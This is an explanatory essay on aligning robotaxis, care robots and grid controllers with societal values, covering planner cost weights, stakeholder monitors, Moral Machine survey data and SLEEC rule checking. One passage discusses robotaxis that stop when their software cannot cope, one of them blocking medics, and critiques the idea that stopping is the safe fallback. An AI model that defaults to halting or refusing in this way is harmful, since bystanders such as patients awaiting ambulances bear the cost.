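# Aligning autonomous vehicles, robots and infrastructure controllers with the values of the societies they operate in

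## What does it mean for a machine that acts in the physical world to respect a society's values?

A cyber-physical agent is a machine whose software senses the physical world, decides what to do and acts with little human direction. Examples include driverless taxis, care robots and the controllers that balance a power grid. The people around these machines are affected by settings they never chose, such as how close a car may come to a cyclist or how long it may block a street. Value alignment is the problem of making such machines act in keeping with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, divides the problem into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values should be encoded, and technical skill gives engineers no special authority to decide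 that.

A cyber-physical agent repeats the same loop, many times a second in a car. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) deliver readings. Software uses them to estimate where the car is and what surrounds it, then predicts what other road users may do next, including how they may react to the car. A planner searches for a good trajectory, meaning a path through space and time, and the car carries out the first small piece of it before the loop starts again with fresh readings. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, compares the situation to a game. The car controls only its own speed and steering, and has to anticipate everyone else's moves.

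### A taxi behind a cyclist

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented 18 experts on automated vehicles with an ordinary problem. A car is driving its passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if it keeps its speed. It comes up behind a cyclist riding half as fast. The other lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and there is no passing zone in sight. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) traces the case to a real drive in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on such a road. A driverless taxi could face the same situation with nobody at the wheel.

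The passenger's progress is a reason to overtake, since every remaining minute of the trip takes two behind this cyclist.

Traffic laws differ from place to place, including on whether a driver may cross the centre line to pass a bicycle. In California, drivers "technically" may not cross a double yellow line to do so, according to *Three Feet for Safety Act*, a guide to the state's passing law by the cycling organisation CalBike. The Highway Code's *Lines and lane markings on the road* lets a British driver cross a solid line, if the road is clear, to overtake a bicycle going at 10 mph or less. North Carolina's transport department, NCDOT, tells drivers that in many cases they may pass on a double yellow line if the cyclist is not turning left and they either leave four feet of clearance or move fully into the left lane.

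Custom differs from the law again. CalBike adds that California police have consistently said they are unlikely to ticket a driver who carefully straddles the line to give a cyclist three feet. So a self-driving taxi that strictly obeys the law there will stay behind a cyclist whom most local drivers would probably pass.

The cyclist's safety is the difficult consideration because it supports both following and passing. A car that stays well back does no harm, but one that follows closely for minutes is stressful to ride in front of. Passing early and leaving plenty of room ends the encounter, while passing too close creates the danger that passing laws exist to prevent.

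Experts who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Views on what it *should* do leaned more towards overtaking. Several experts favoured it, and only one, the group's specialist in law, argued explicitly that the car should stay behind. This is weak evidence about what any society wants, because 12 of the 18 experts were academics, the researchers recruited the first participants through their own networks, and the main question asked for a prediction. It does show that informed people who mostly put safety first can disagree about whether a car should use an empty lane to overtake.

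The lawyer's side has a serious argument. According to an interview in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, obeying traffic law is how people hold automated vehicles accountable, so only the need to avoid a collision can justify breaking it. On that view, the taxi may cross the line to avoid hitting the cyclist, but not because of a meeting. Police discretion also looks different at scale, because a company that writes the manoeuvre into its software makes that judgement for every car in the fleet, while a human driver who straddles the line makes it only for that one occasion.

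### Values, norms, preferences and technical safety

A value is something people hold to be good or important across many situations, such as safety, privacy or fairness. Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's fuller definition, in which values are beliefs about desirable goals that motivate action, serve as standards and have an order of importance for whoever holds them. A norm is narrower than a value because it is a legal or customary rule that permits, requires or forbids something in a given situation, such as "do not cross the solid line".

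People usually adopt norms to serve their values, but the norms don't always serve them well. By September 2021, 35 US states required drivers to leave cyclists at least three feet of space, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. These laws are meant to protect cyclists, but it is unclear whether they do. An analysis of 18,534 cyclist deaths, which the agency cites, found no significant safety effect.

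The same value can also support different actions. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that Schwartz's values are too abstract to link directly to behaviour. The interviews support this. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, to avoid a risky manoeuvre, and another cited it as a reason to overtake, to avoid disrupting the traffic. A planner needs something closer to a value system, which is a set of values together with the priority or weight that a person or group gives each of them. People's value systems differ and may share no common scale.

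A preference belongs to one person at one time, such as a passenger's wish to go faster. Preferences are comparatively easy to observe, which is a reason to align machines with them. Gabriel objects that they can rest on false information or be malicious, and that people in bad circumstances may come to want less. If cyclists have stopped complaining about a road where cars always pass too close, their silence is poor evidence that they do not value their safety.

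Technical safety, which is separate from all of these, means that the brakes work, the sensors detect the cyclist and the software does not freeze. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) surveys engineering standards that address it, such as ISO 26262 and UL 4600. Any acceptable taxi needs technical safety, but this does not determine whether the taxi should follow the cyclist or overtake, because with good sensors and an empty lane it can do either safely.

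### Where values enter the loop

The most obvious place is the planner's objective. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, built the cyclist case as a simulation in which the planner looks for the path with the lowest cost:

J = w₁ · length + w₂ · smoothness + w₃ · obstacle clearance + w₄ · traffic rule

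Each term measures how badly a path does on one count, and each w is a weight that a designer picks. The weights express a value system whether or not anyone thinks of them that way. For example, a simplified formula could add one point for every second of travel and w₄ points for crossing the centre line. The simulated car took 35 seconds to reach its goal when it stayed behind the cyclist and 18 seconds when it overtook, so under this formula it would overtake whenever w₄ was below 17. A designer who sets w₄ at 10 has decided, probably without putting it in those words, that crossing the line is as bad as adding ten seconds to a passenger's trip.

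Designers can instead make the line a hard limit, which the car won't cross however much time it would save. In a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, Gerdes and Thornton explain that if an obstacle then blocks the lane, the car stops, has no legal way to continue, and adds to the obstruction for everyone behind it. If crossing the line carried only a penalty, the car could move into the other lane or onto the shoulder, whichever had the lower penalty.

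A monitor is a separate piece of software that checks the car's behaviour as it drives. The one that Suryana and colleagues built gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of three stakeholders, a stakeholder being anyone affected by what the machine does:

- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car keeps to its own side, and falls as it moves into the oncoming lane.
- The cyclist's score drops when the car comes within 8 metres, and drops further once it has spent 5 seconds that close.
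- The driver's score stays at 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After that it decays as e^(−0.2(t − 10)), where t is the number of seconds spent that close.

If any score falls below 0.7, the monitor orders a new plan, and the planner can temporarily lower the penalty for entering the forbidden lane. By the formula, the driver's score reaches 0.7 at about 11.8 seconds. In the simulation, the monitor ordered a new plan at 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed the line, passed the cyclist and moved back. The driver's impatience triggered the change, not the cyclist's discomfort. The manoeuvre also lowered the policymaker's score. With the same constant, 0.2, that score falls below 0.7 when the car is more than about 1.8 metres over the line. The monitor can detect when someone's reasons are being neglected, but it cannot decide whose reasons should give way,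 and Suryana and colleagues leave that choice to future work.

People also apply values before the loop starts, when they choose where and when the machine may run. In November 2026 California ordered the robotaxi company Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The order followed what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Torchinsky's *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (2026) reported that by the next day Waymo was withdrawing from highways across the country. Such restrictions are crude, but they work without any agreement on weights. An operator could deal with the cyclist the same way, by keeping its taxis off narrow roads with solid lines.

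The remaining option is to hand control to a human. Several of the Delft experts expected the driver to take the wheel and overtake, which shifts the choice, and presumably the blame, to the driver. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its company can refer the question to a remote employee, or the taxi can default to stopping.

### How this differs from aligning a chatbot

Much of the work on value alignment concerns chatbots, and only some of it applies to machines that act in the physical world. Sifakis contrasts a driving agent with a communicating one, whose norms include politeness, sincerity and relevance. A cyclist who encounters an autonomous vehicle has not chosen to interact with it, as a chatbot's user has, and cannot simply end the interaction. A collision also cannot be undone, whereas a reader can ignore or correct a bad answer before it has any effect, though this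 is less true now that language models carry out long tasks on computers unattended.

Gabriel notes that machines increasingly act too fast for people to judge each action. At 30 mph a taxi covers more than 13 metres a second, so half a second of hesitation uses up most of the 8 metres that the simulation treats as too close to a cyclist. People therefore have to settle the trade-offs beforehand, for situations they can only partly foresee.

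An autonomous taxi acts on estimates of its surroundings, whereas a chatbot receives the exact text its user typed. The taxi may detect a shape that is probably a cyclist, probably about to swerve around a pothole. This uncertainty makes even a simple norm hard to specify. For a rule like "leave cyclists four feet", somebody has to decide how likely the taxi must be to leave that much space. Sifakis puts the tolerable failure rate for safety-critical tasks at around one failure per hundred million hours of operation, and holds that AI components cannot yet reach it.

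Lawmakers have also refined traffic law over decades. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses that the duties it imposes vary with the situation and the jurisdiction, as with the solid line. Autonomous vehicles have an advantage over chatbots here, because society has already written down many of the norms for driving. But those norms mostly assume a human driver, and they work tolerably because drivers use judgement and police officers use discretion. Arizona now counts the automated driving system as the legal driver, according to *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials*. The system must therefore obey the rule about the line, but its legal status doesn't settle what it should do about the cyclist.

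### User, operator and society

An autonomous taxi aligned with its user serves the passenger's wishes, while one aligned with its operator serves the company that runs it, which cares about fares, reputation and its crash record. Alignment with society means respecting the values and norms of everyone the taxi affects, including cyclists. Noriega and Plaza list owners, builders and users as the stakeholders in a system, but they have in mind online systems that people enter with an established identity. Bystanders on a street don't enter the taxi's system this way, so such a list can easily leave them out.

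Whose interests people expect a vehicle to serve depends partly on who owns it. MIT Media Lab's *Future forward proposal for a system of streets and autonomous vehicles* observes that people easily assume a private car should serve its owner and a public bus should serve the public. A private company owns a robotaxi but sells rides in it to anyone, so neither assumption quite fits.

Most of the time the distinction makes no difference, because nobody gains from a crash. It starts to matter when a taxi meets something its software cannot handle and stops in front of an ambulance. The passenger is unhurt, and a stationary car is about the easiest outcome for the operator to defend, but the delay harms the patient waiting for the ambulance. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) challenges the assumption that stopping is a safe fallback, and cites a robotaxi that blocked medics on their way to a mass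 shooting in Austin, Texas. California has since decided to penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The penalty gives operators a reason to care about the patient, but a shorter delay can still harm someone who is bleeding.

### Verification and validation

Suppose people have agreed on what the taxi should do, and engineers have written it down as a specification, a precise statement they can check its behaviour against. The taxi may still fail to meet the specification, or the specification may fail to express what people wanted. Checking for the first problem is called verification, and checking for the second is called validation. Tzeng and Dignum make much the same distinction.

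Suppose, for example, that the simulated monitor's specification requires all three scores to stay at 0.7 or above, and a taxi drops back to 13 metres behind the cyclist for the rest of the trip. The policymaker's score is 1 because the taxi keeps to its own side of the road. The cyclist's score is 1 because the taxi is more than 8 metres away. The driver's score is also 1, because the taxi is more than 12 metres away and the timer for the driver's patience never starts. The taxi passes verification even though the passenger misses the meeting, because the formula uses time spent close behind a bicycle as a stand-in for impatience and does not measure lateness. Testing against the scores would not reveal this, so someone has to go back to the passengers and ask.

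Engineers may have to ask what a society values more than once. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and machines. If California adopted North Carolina's rule on passing cyclists, a taxi that engineers had verified against the old rule would keep waiting behind the cyclist, as its specification required.

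## How can a society's values be found out?

Before engineers can set a weight such as w₄ for a society, someone has to find out what its members value. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) splits this work into three steps. Researchers identify which values matter in a particular setting, estimate how each stakeholder ranks them, and combine the individual rankings into one for the group. For the taxi behind the cyclist, the first step might identify safety, punctuality, lawfulness and comfort. The second might show that a passenger puts punctuality above lawfulness when the road is empty, while someone who lives on that road ranks them the other way round. Combining the rankings is a problem for voting theory, and the result depends on how accurately the first two steps were done.

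Skipping the first step and starting from a ready-made list of values, such as Schwartz's, has three drawbacks. Experts drew up such lists without the stakeholders. People also rank values differently in different settings, so someone who usually prefers freedom to safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. And nobody can rank a value that isn't on the list. If the taxi's designers never think of the stress of having a car close behind, they won't learn about it by polling people on safety and punctuality.

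Researchers can find out a society's values by asking people or watching them. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* warns that questionnaires often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match real behaviour. But behaviour alone doesn't reveal people's reasons. A driver who stays behind a cyclist may be considerate, afraid of a fine or in no hurry, and software that infers values from behaviour has to make assumptions about the reason. The paper therefore recommends collecting people's actions together with the justifications they give.

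### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to measure people's priorities for driverless cars is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed a driverless car that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. The groups had one to five members, picked from 20 characters that included babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals and dogs.

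Visitors played in sessions of 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six factors, with two dilemmas for each: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. In those 12, the site also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

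The randomisation lets researchers isolate one factor at a time. Over millions of dilemmas, young and elderly characters are about equally likely to be passengers or jaywalkers, so a difference in how often visitors spare them must come from age. Awad and colleagues express it as an average marginal component effect:

AMCE(age) = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly) = 0.49

One of the two groups has to die, so a difference of 0.49 means that visitors spared the young about three times in four. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They had weaker but clear preferences for sparing women, athletic people and people of high status. They cared little whether the car swerved.

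The researchers then scored each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents on all nine factors, and an algorithm grouped the countries with the most similar scores into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. Preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women.

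These visitors chose to play, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and tell policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They defend the data by noting that the clusters match known cultural groupings, and that visitors from more economically unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. Random clicking would not produce such patterns. But the patterns are better evidence of differences between countries than of what people in any one country want, since people who enjoy online dilemmas about cars may differ from their neighbours in much the same way everywhere. Awad and colleagues add that their sample probably resembles the early adopters of driverless cars. That would make the data more useful to a manufacturer than to a regulator, who also has to consider pedestrians who will never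 buy one.

The dilemmas also left out uncertainty, since visitors knew for sure who was a doctor and who would die. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. A real planner works with probabilities, and a camera cannot tell a doctor from an executive, so most of the 20 characters are defined by traits a car could not act on.

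Critics have also objected that cars will hardly ever face such choices. Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree on a rule beforehand, however rare the cases are. That is a fair reason to have a rule for crashes, but it doesn't make the answers informative about the cyclist's case, where nobody has to die and the trade-off is between a few seconds, some discomfort and a painted line.

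### When equal treatment is an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine site could not say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can. They asked 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, in samples roughly matched to their countries' populations, how cars should be programmed on eight of the nine factors. A randomly chosen half had to pick a group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally.

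When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% chose it when the choice was between children and the elderly. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every factor except the number of lives. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

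In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues argue that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, by deciding each dilemma on some other factor. If millions had done so, age would have come out near the bottom of the nine factors. They also object that the first two options used the word "kill" and the third did not. The third option could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

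A second experiment gives this objection some support. Bigman and Gray asked 843 Americans the same questions but worded the third option to mention killing, and on half of the questions support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower. On jaywalking, equality lost its majority, and 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The participants came from a different online panel, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status.

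The reply also contains previously unpublished data from the website. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with a slider for each factor, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, and 585,531 people moved at least one. Most sliders confirmed the earlier results, including the preference for the young. The exception was social status, where people who had favoured executives over the homeless in the dilemmas set the slider to equal treatment.

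The slider data come from the same self-selected visitors, who had just made 13 forced choices, so I don't think designers should favor these data over the better samples when the two conflict.

 

Both sources support a planner that saves more lives rather than fewer, and neither supports one that sorts people by gender, fitness or status. The sources conflict on age, so nobody can claim a public mandate for sparing the young, especially where an official rule forbids distinctions by personal features, as the German ethics commission's does.

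Researchers still use the forced choices as a benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how far their nine effects lie from the human ones. A model that ignores social status therefore scores worse, even though visitors rejected the status preference once they had sliders. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies country scores to robots in dilemmas where nobody dies. For sparing the larger group, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68. Japan's zero means only that its preference was the weakest of the 117 ranked countries, not that its visitors were indifferent to numbers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters, each with weights fitted to its visitors' clicks, to study how rankings might be combined.

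### Why stated values and choices diverge

Awad and colleagues explain the gap between people's choices and their stated values on social status as an implicit bias, which people act on in a quick choice but would not want a car to copy. Choices are therefore not automatically more reliable evidence of what people value. Stated values are also distorted, because people like to give answers that make them look good, such as "treat everyone equally".

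The form of a question can affect the answer even when people have nothing to hide. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about allocating kidneys, cites earlier research on economic preferences in which people made different trade-offs when they chose between two options than when they filled in the value that would make the options equal. A researcher could ask passengers to choose between the simulated 35-second trip behind the cyclist and the 18-second trip across the line, or ask how many seconds a car must save before crossing is worth it. Someone might choose the faster trip, which implies that w₄ is below 17, and then answer "30 seconds" to the second question, which implies that it is 30.

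People may also have no settled preference to report. Awad and colleagues allow that the two kinds of survey may reflect different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences", and expect that opinions may change once driverless cars have killed identifiable people. If so, people need a chance to think, and a better questionnaire won't solve the problem. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* proposes software that shows people the ranking of values it has inferred for them and asks about specific choices. A mismatch between the ranking and a choice may mean that the software misread what someone did, or that the list lacks a value they care about. The passenger with two values for w₄ could then see both and decide which to keep.

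### Asking about ordinary driving

Suryana and colleagues let the 18 experts they interviewed name the relevant factors themselves, whereas the Moral Machine's designers had fixed nine in advance. Before seeing the cyclist, the experts answered open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and which moral aspects matter. The researchers broke the answers into single statements and separated the recommended behaviour, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the reason for it. They coded the statements independently and resolved disagreements by discussion.

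This produced thirteen categories of reasons. Some are predictable, such as safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency and comfort. Others would be hard to discover by asking people about crash dilemmas. For example, experts wanted cars to be courteous, to make their intentions clear and to cut emissions by driving smoothly, and one warned that lanes reserved for automated vehicles would shut out people who can't afford them.

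Interviews also preserve detail that a ranking would lose. One expert wanted cars to keep up with surrounding traffic even if that meant departing from the speed limit, but to obey the law at roundabouts, where local drivers ignore it. Safety probably explains both answers. A designer who wrote down only "follow local custom" or "obey the law" would get one of these cases wrong.

From the interviews, Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines:

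- Safety always comes first.
- Where strict legal compliance would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing, provided that safety is fully maintained.
- Obeying the law remains the default, and carefully limited departures need a higher-priority value to justify them.

When the oncoming lane is empty, these guidelines favour passing the cyclist. But much depends on what "fully maintained" means. Overtaking always adds some risk, and one of the experts remarked that a car required to avoid all risk might never move. The guidelines don't specify how much risk is acceptable, and the planner needs that information.

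Eighteen interviews also cannot show how widely people share a reason. Five of the thirteen categories came from a single expert each, and the researchers interviewed nobody as a cyclist or a passenger. The list is well suited to deciding what a larger survey should ask about, but it is a poor basis for setting weights.

### Value sensitive design and IEEE 7000

Value sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, brings stakeholders into the design of a particular product. Its practitioners distinguish direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect ones, who are affected by it but rarely or never use it. A cyclist, for example, is an indirect stakeholder of an autonomous taxi. Practitioners discuss concrete material, such as photos or videos of the setting, with people, which avoids the vagueness of a general questionnaire. But someone has to moderate each session, so, as *Value Inference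 in Sociotechnical Systems* notes, these studies usually involve few people.

Value-based engineering turns this approach into a procedure for companies. It grew up alongside a project of the engineering association IEEE, which began in 2016 and led to the standard IEEE 7000 in 2021. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, describe the procedure. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the IEEE project and wrote its first drafts, so this is an insider's account. The procedure starts with three questions for stakeholders, each taken from a school of ethics:

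- What good and bad consequences could the system have for everyone it affects?
- What could widespread use do to people's character?
- Which of the values found so far are so important that everyone should have to protect them?

Spiekermann and Winkler tried the questions on a start-up that planned to offer video consultations with doctors and referrals to specialists. Its business plan mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. Stakeholder representatives came up with 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms, including patients who lie to get a sick note and doctors who compete for ratings. The question about consequences produced the most ideas, while the question about character produced the most original ones. For a self-driving taxi, the character question might lead people to ask whether passengers who get used to quick overtaking become less patient when they drive.

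A specialist then grouped the 467 effects under 14 core values, mainly by counting which values came up most often. The company ranked them. The researchers recommended putting knowledge sharing among doctors first, but the chief executive chose equal access for patients. The two choices would have led to different products. Under the procedure, stakeholders are asked to consent to the ranking and executives to endorse it by name, so outsiders can see who decided. This record makes the company accountable for its priorities, but it doesn't show that society shares them.

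Pfister, Vierhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply similar ideas to a factory that tracks its workers to keep them away from robots. In their example, a worker wants the option to withdraw consent to tracking, while a manager wants to know who entered a dangerous area. The resulting requirement puts safety first. The system shall "always" warn a worker who enters, so workers cannot opt out. Both the worker and the manager are personas, fictional people the researchers invented to represent groups. Personas can reveal a conflict early and with little effort, but a real workforce might have accepted tracking near the robots and refused it everywhere else.

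### From a value to a requirement

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage method for turning a value into a requirement that software can check. Its example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs, detects emergencies and adapts when the patient changes what it may record.

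During elicitation, engineers and stakeholders describe in ordinary language what the system should do and which principles it should respect. Here the main principles are privacy and autonomy. Software cannot measure autonomy, so the method uses an observable proxy, the patient's consent. The stakeholders also describe how the system should adapt, for example by recording fewer vital signs when a patient switches from full to partial monitoring.

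To model the principles, engineers write each one down as a goal alongside the system's ordinary goals. The entry for consent lists the value (autonomy), the sources (medical ethics and data-protection law) and the content (monitor only what the patient has authorised). Engineers then break the goals down into tasks, such as explaining the purpose of monitoring, obtaining consent and applying a new consent setting.

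A program translates the goals and tasks into "when this happens, do that" rules, and a checker searches for situations in which the rules conflict. It found a conflict between a rule that the system must not track vital signs outdoors after a patient switches to partial monitoring and a rule that it must continue outdoor tracking once started. If a patient cuts back consent during a walk, the controller therefore has no permitted action.

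In **negotiation**, people decide what to compromise on. Two experts in requirements engineering met the network's engineer, who explained that switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they deleted the restriction on outdoor tracking.

The checker found the contradiction on paper, which is much better than discovering it on a patient. The negotiation is harder to defend, because three technical specialists let monitoring continue in another form after a patient had withdrawn consent to some of it. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard" constraints such as safety, which are not negotiable, from "soft" values such as privacy, which allow trade-offs. Yet their own entry for consent cites data-protection law as a source, so treating consent as negotiable was itself a decision about values.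 No patient was at the meeting to say whether patients would accept anonymous tracking to keep the alarm working or would rather take the sensors off.

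## How can values be written as rules a machine can follow?

SLEEC rules, which exposed the contradiction in the body-sensor network, express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirements in the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z". Engineers write them in a small formal language that is similar enough to English that lawyers and ethicists can read it, but precise enough for software to check.

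Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out a process for turning principles into rules a machine can follow. Their example is ALMI, a prototype care robot that has an arm and helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Its developers worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two tasks for the robot: helping to cook a simple pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or a fire.

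### From a principle to a rule

The process starts with a list of what the robot can detect and do, because rules can refer only to what is on it. Some capabilities are events, which happen at an instant. HumanOnFloor occurs when the robot spots someone lying on the floor, and CallEmergencySupport occurs when it calls for help. Others are measures, which the robot can look up when it needs them, such as whether the user is busy (userOccupied). The list already raises questions about values, since a camera that detects falls also films visitors.

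A group of stakeholders, ideally including users, lawyers and ethicists as well as developers, then chooses the principles that matter. One is autonomy, which needs a proxy, as it did in the sensor network. For a robot that might call for help, the proxy is whether the person agrees to the call. The robot can ask aloud and recognise the answer, so engineers can map the proxy to a measure, humanAssents. If the robot couldn't hear the answer, the group would have to add that capability or drop the rule.

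That is enough to write R3, ALMI's rule for falls. Its base part expresses a duty of care:

`when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

Autonomy enters through a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces the normal response:

`unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

If the person on the floor does not agree, the robot must not call anyone for four minutes. This rule reduces autonomy to a yes or no answer to one question, and respect for autonomy to a four-minute delay. The principle does not imply four minutes rather than two or twenty, so somebody has to choose the number.

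### How exceptions combine

The general form of a rule is:

when *event* and *condition* then *response* within *time*, unless *condition* then *other response*

A rule must specify an event and a response, but its other parts are optional. For example, ALMI's rule R1 makes the robot tell the user about a scheduled meal within ten minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case it reminds them later. If a defeater (an "unless" condition) gives no other response, the rule lapses.

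A rule can have several exceptions, called defeaters, and their order matters. In the standard example, a nursing-home robot opens the curtains when a user asks. If the user is undressed, privacy overrides the request, so the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. If the undressed user is also highly distressed, the distress overrides privacy and the robot opens them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this rule into ordinary logic:

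(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Here a means that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. The obligations are o (open the curtains), n (do not open them) and s (say why). The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Standard software can work out from these rules what the robot ought to do. If the user asks but is neither dressed nor highly distressed, the software derives that the robot should not open the curtains and should say why.

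The translation depends on what "unless" means. Troquard and colleagues argue that "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" suggests, but does not imply, that the curtains stay closed if the user is undressed. Similarly, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not rule out her joining remotely from Rome. Because "unless" alone would let the robot either open the curtains or keep them closed, the rule has to state what happens in each exceptional case.

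Researchers don't fully agree on which exception takes priority. Troquard and colleagues apply a later defeater only if all the earlier ones hold, while Calinescu and colleagues apply the outermost defeater whose condition is true, regardless of the others. The curtain rule gives the same result on both readings, but it would not if its last clause required the robot to fetch a nurse for a highly distressed user. If that user were dressed, the robot would open the curtains on Troquard's reading and fetch a nurse on Calinescu's. An ethicist who writes "unless" therefore needs to know which reading the software uses.

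### A smoke alarm and a refusal of help

ALMI's rule for fires, R2, looks harmless:

`when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`

It can clash with R3. Calinescu and colleagues print a four-minute ban in R3 but mention three minutes when they explain the clash. With the rule as printed, suppose that the alarm sounds one minute after a fall:

- At minute 0, the robot finds someone on the floor who refuses help. R3 forbids a call until minute 4.
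- At minute 1, the smoke alarm goes off. R2 requires a call by minute 3.
- At minute 3, R2's deadline passes while R3's ban is still in force. The robot has had to break one rule or the other.
- At minute 4, the ban ends, a minute too late.

The rules conflict only if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot has until minute 5 to call, so it can obey both rules by waiting a minute for the ban to end. But the home may be on fire during that minute, so rules can be consistent and still be bad.

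Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot in the example could then call at any time between minutes 1 and 3. Even if the alarm sounded at the moment of the fall, the ban would end a minute before the deadline. But the rules can still conflict if the alarm sounds before the fall. If the alarm sounds at minute 0, and the user falls and refuses help at minute 1.5, before the robot has called, the new ban lasts until minute 2.5, but R2's deadline is minute 2. The robot would avoid this by always calling as soon as it heard the alarm, but R2 doesn't require that.

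The shorter ban also means that the robot respects a refusal for one minute instead of four in every fall, even when there is no fire. Making the smoke alarm an exception would have solved the problem without shortening the ban. Calinescu and colleagues let the alarm take priority in their description of the running robot, but their revised rules contain no such exception.

### What the checkers find

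Two families of tools search for such problems automatically. SLEEC-TK translates rules into processes, which describe step by step what may happen and when, and compares them in pairs to find conflicts and redundant rules. Its output is hard for non-technical stakeholders to interpret, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to help explain it. LEGOS-SLEEC, the checker used on the sensor network, translates the whole rule set into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for a sequence of events that satisfies them all.

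Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, explain how the solver detects each kind of problem:

- For a conflict, it looks for a sequence of events that triggers a rule and breaks none. If a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and must also keep them closed for 40, no such sequence exists. For a conflict like the one between R2 and R3, it looks for a situation that no later action can rescue.
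- For redundancy, it removes a rule and looks for a way to break it while obeying the rest. A 30-minute limit for opening the curtains adds nothing if other rules already make the robot do it within 20.
- For insufficiency, people describe a bad outcome, and the solver looks for a way to reach it without breaking any rule.
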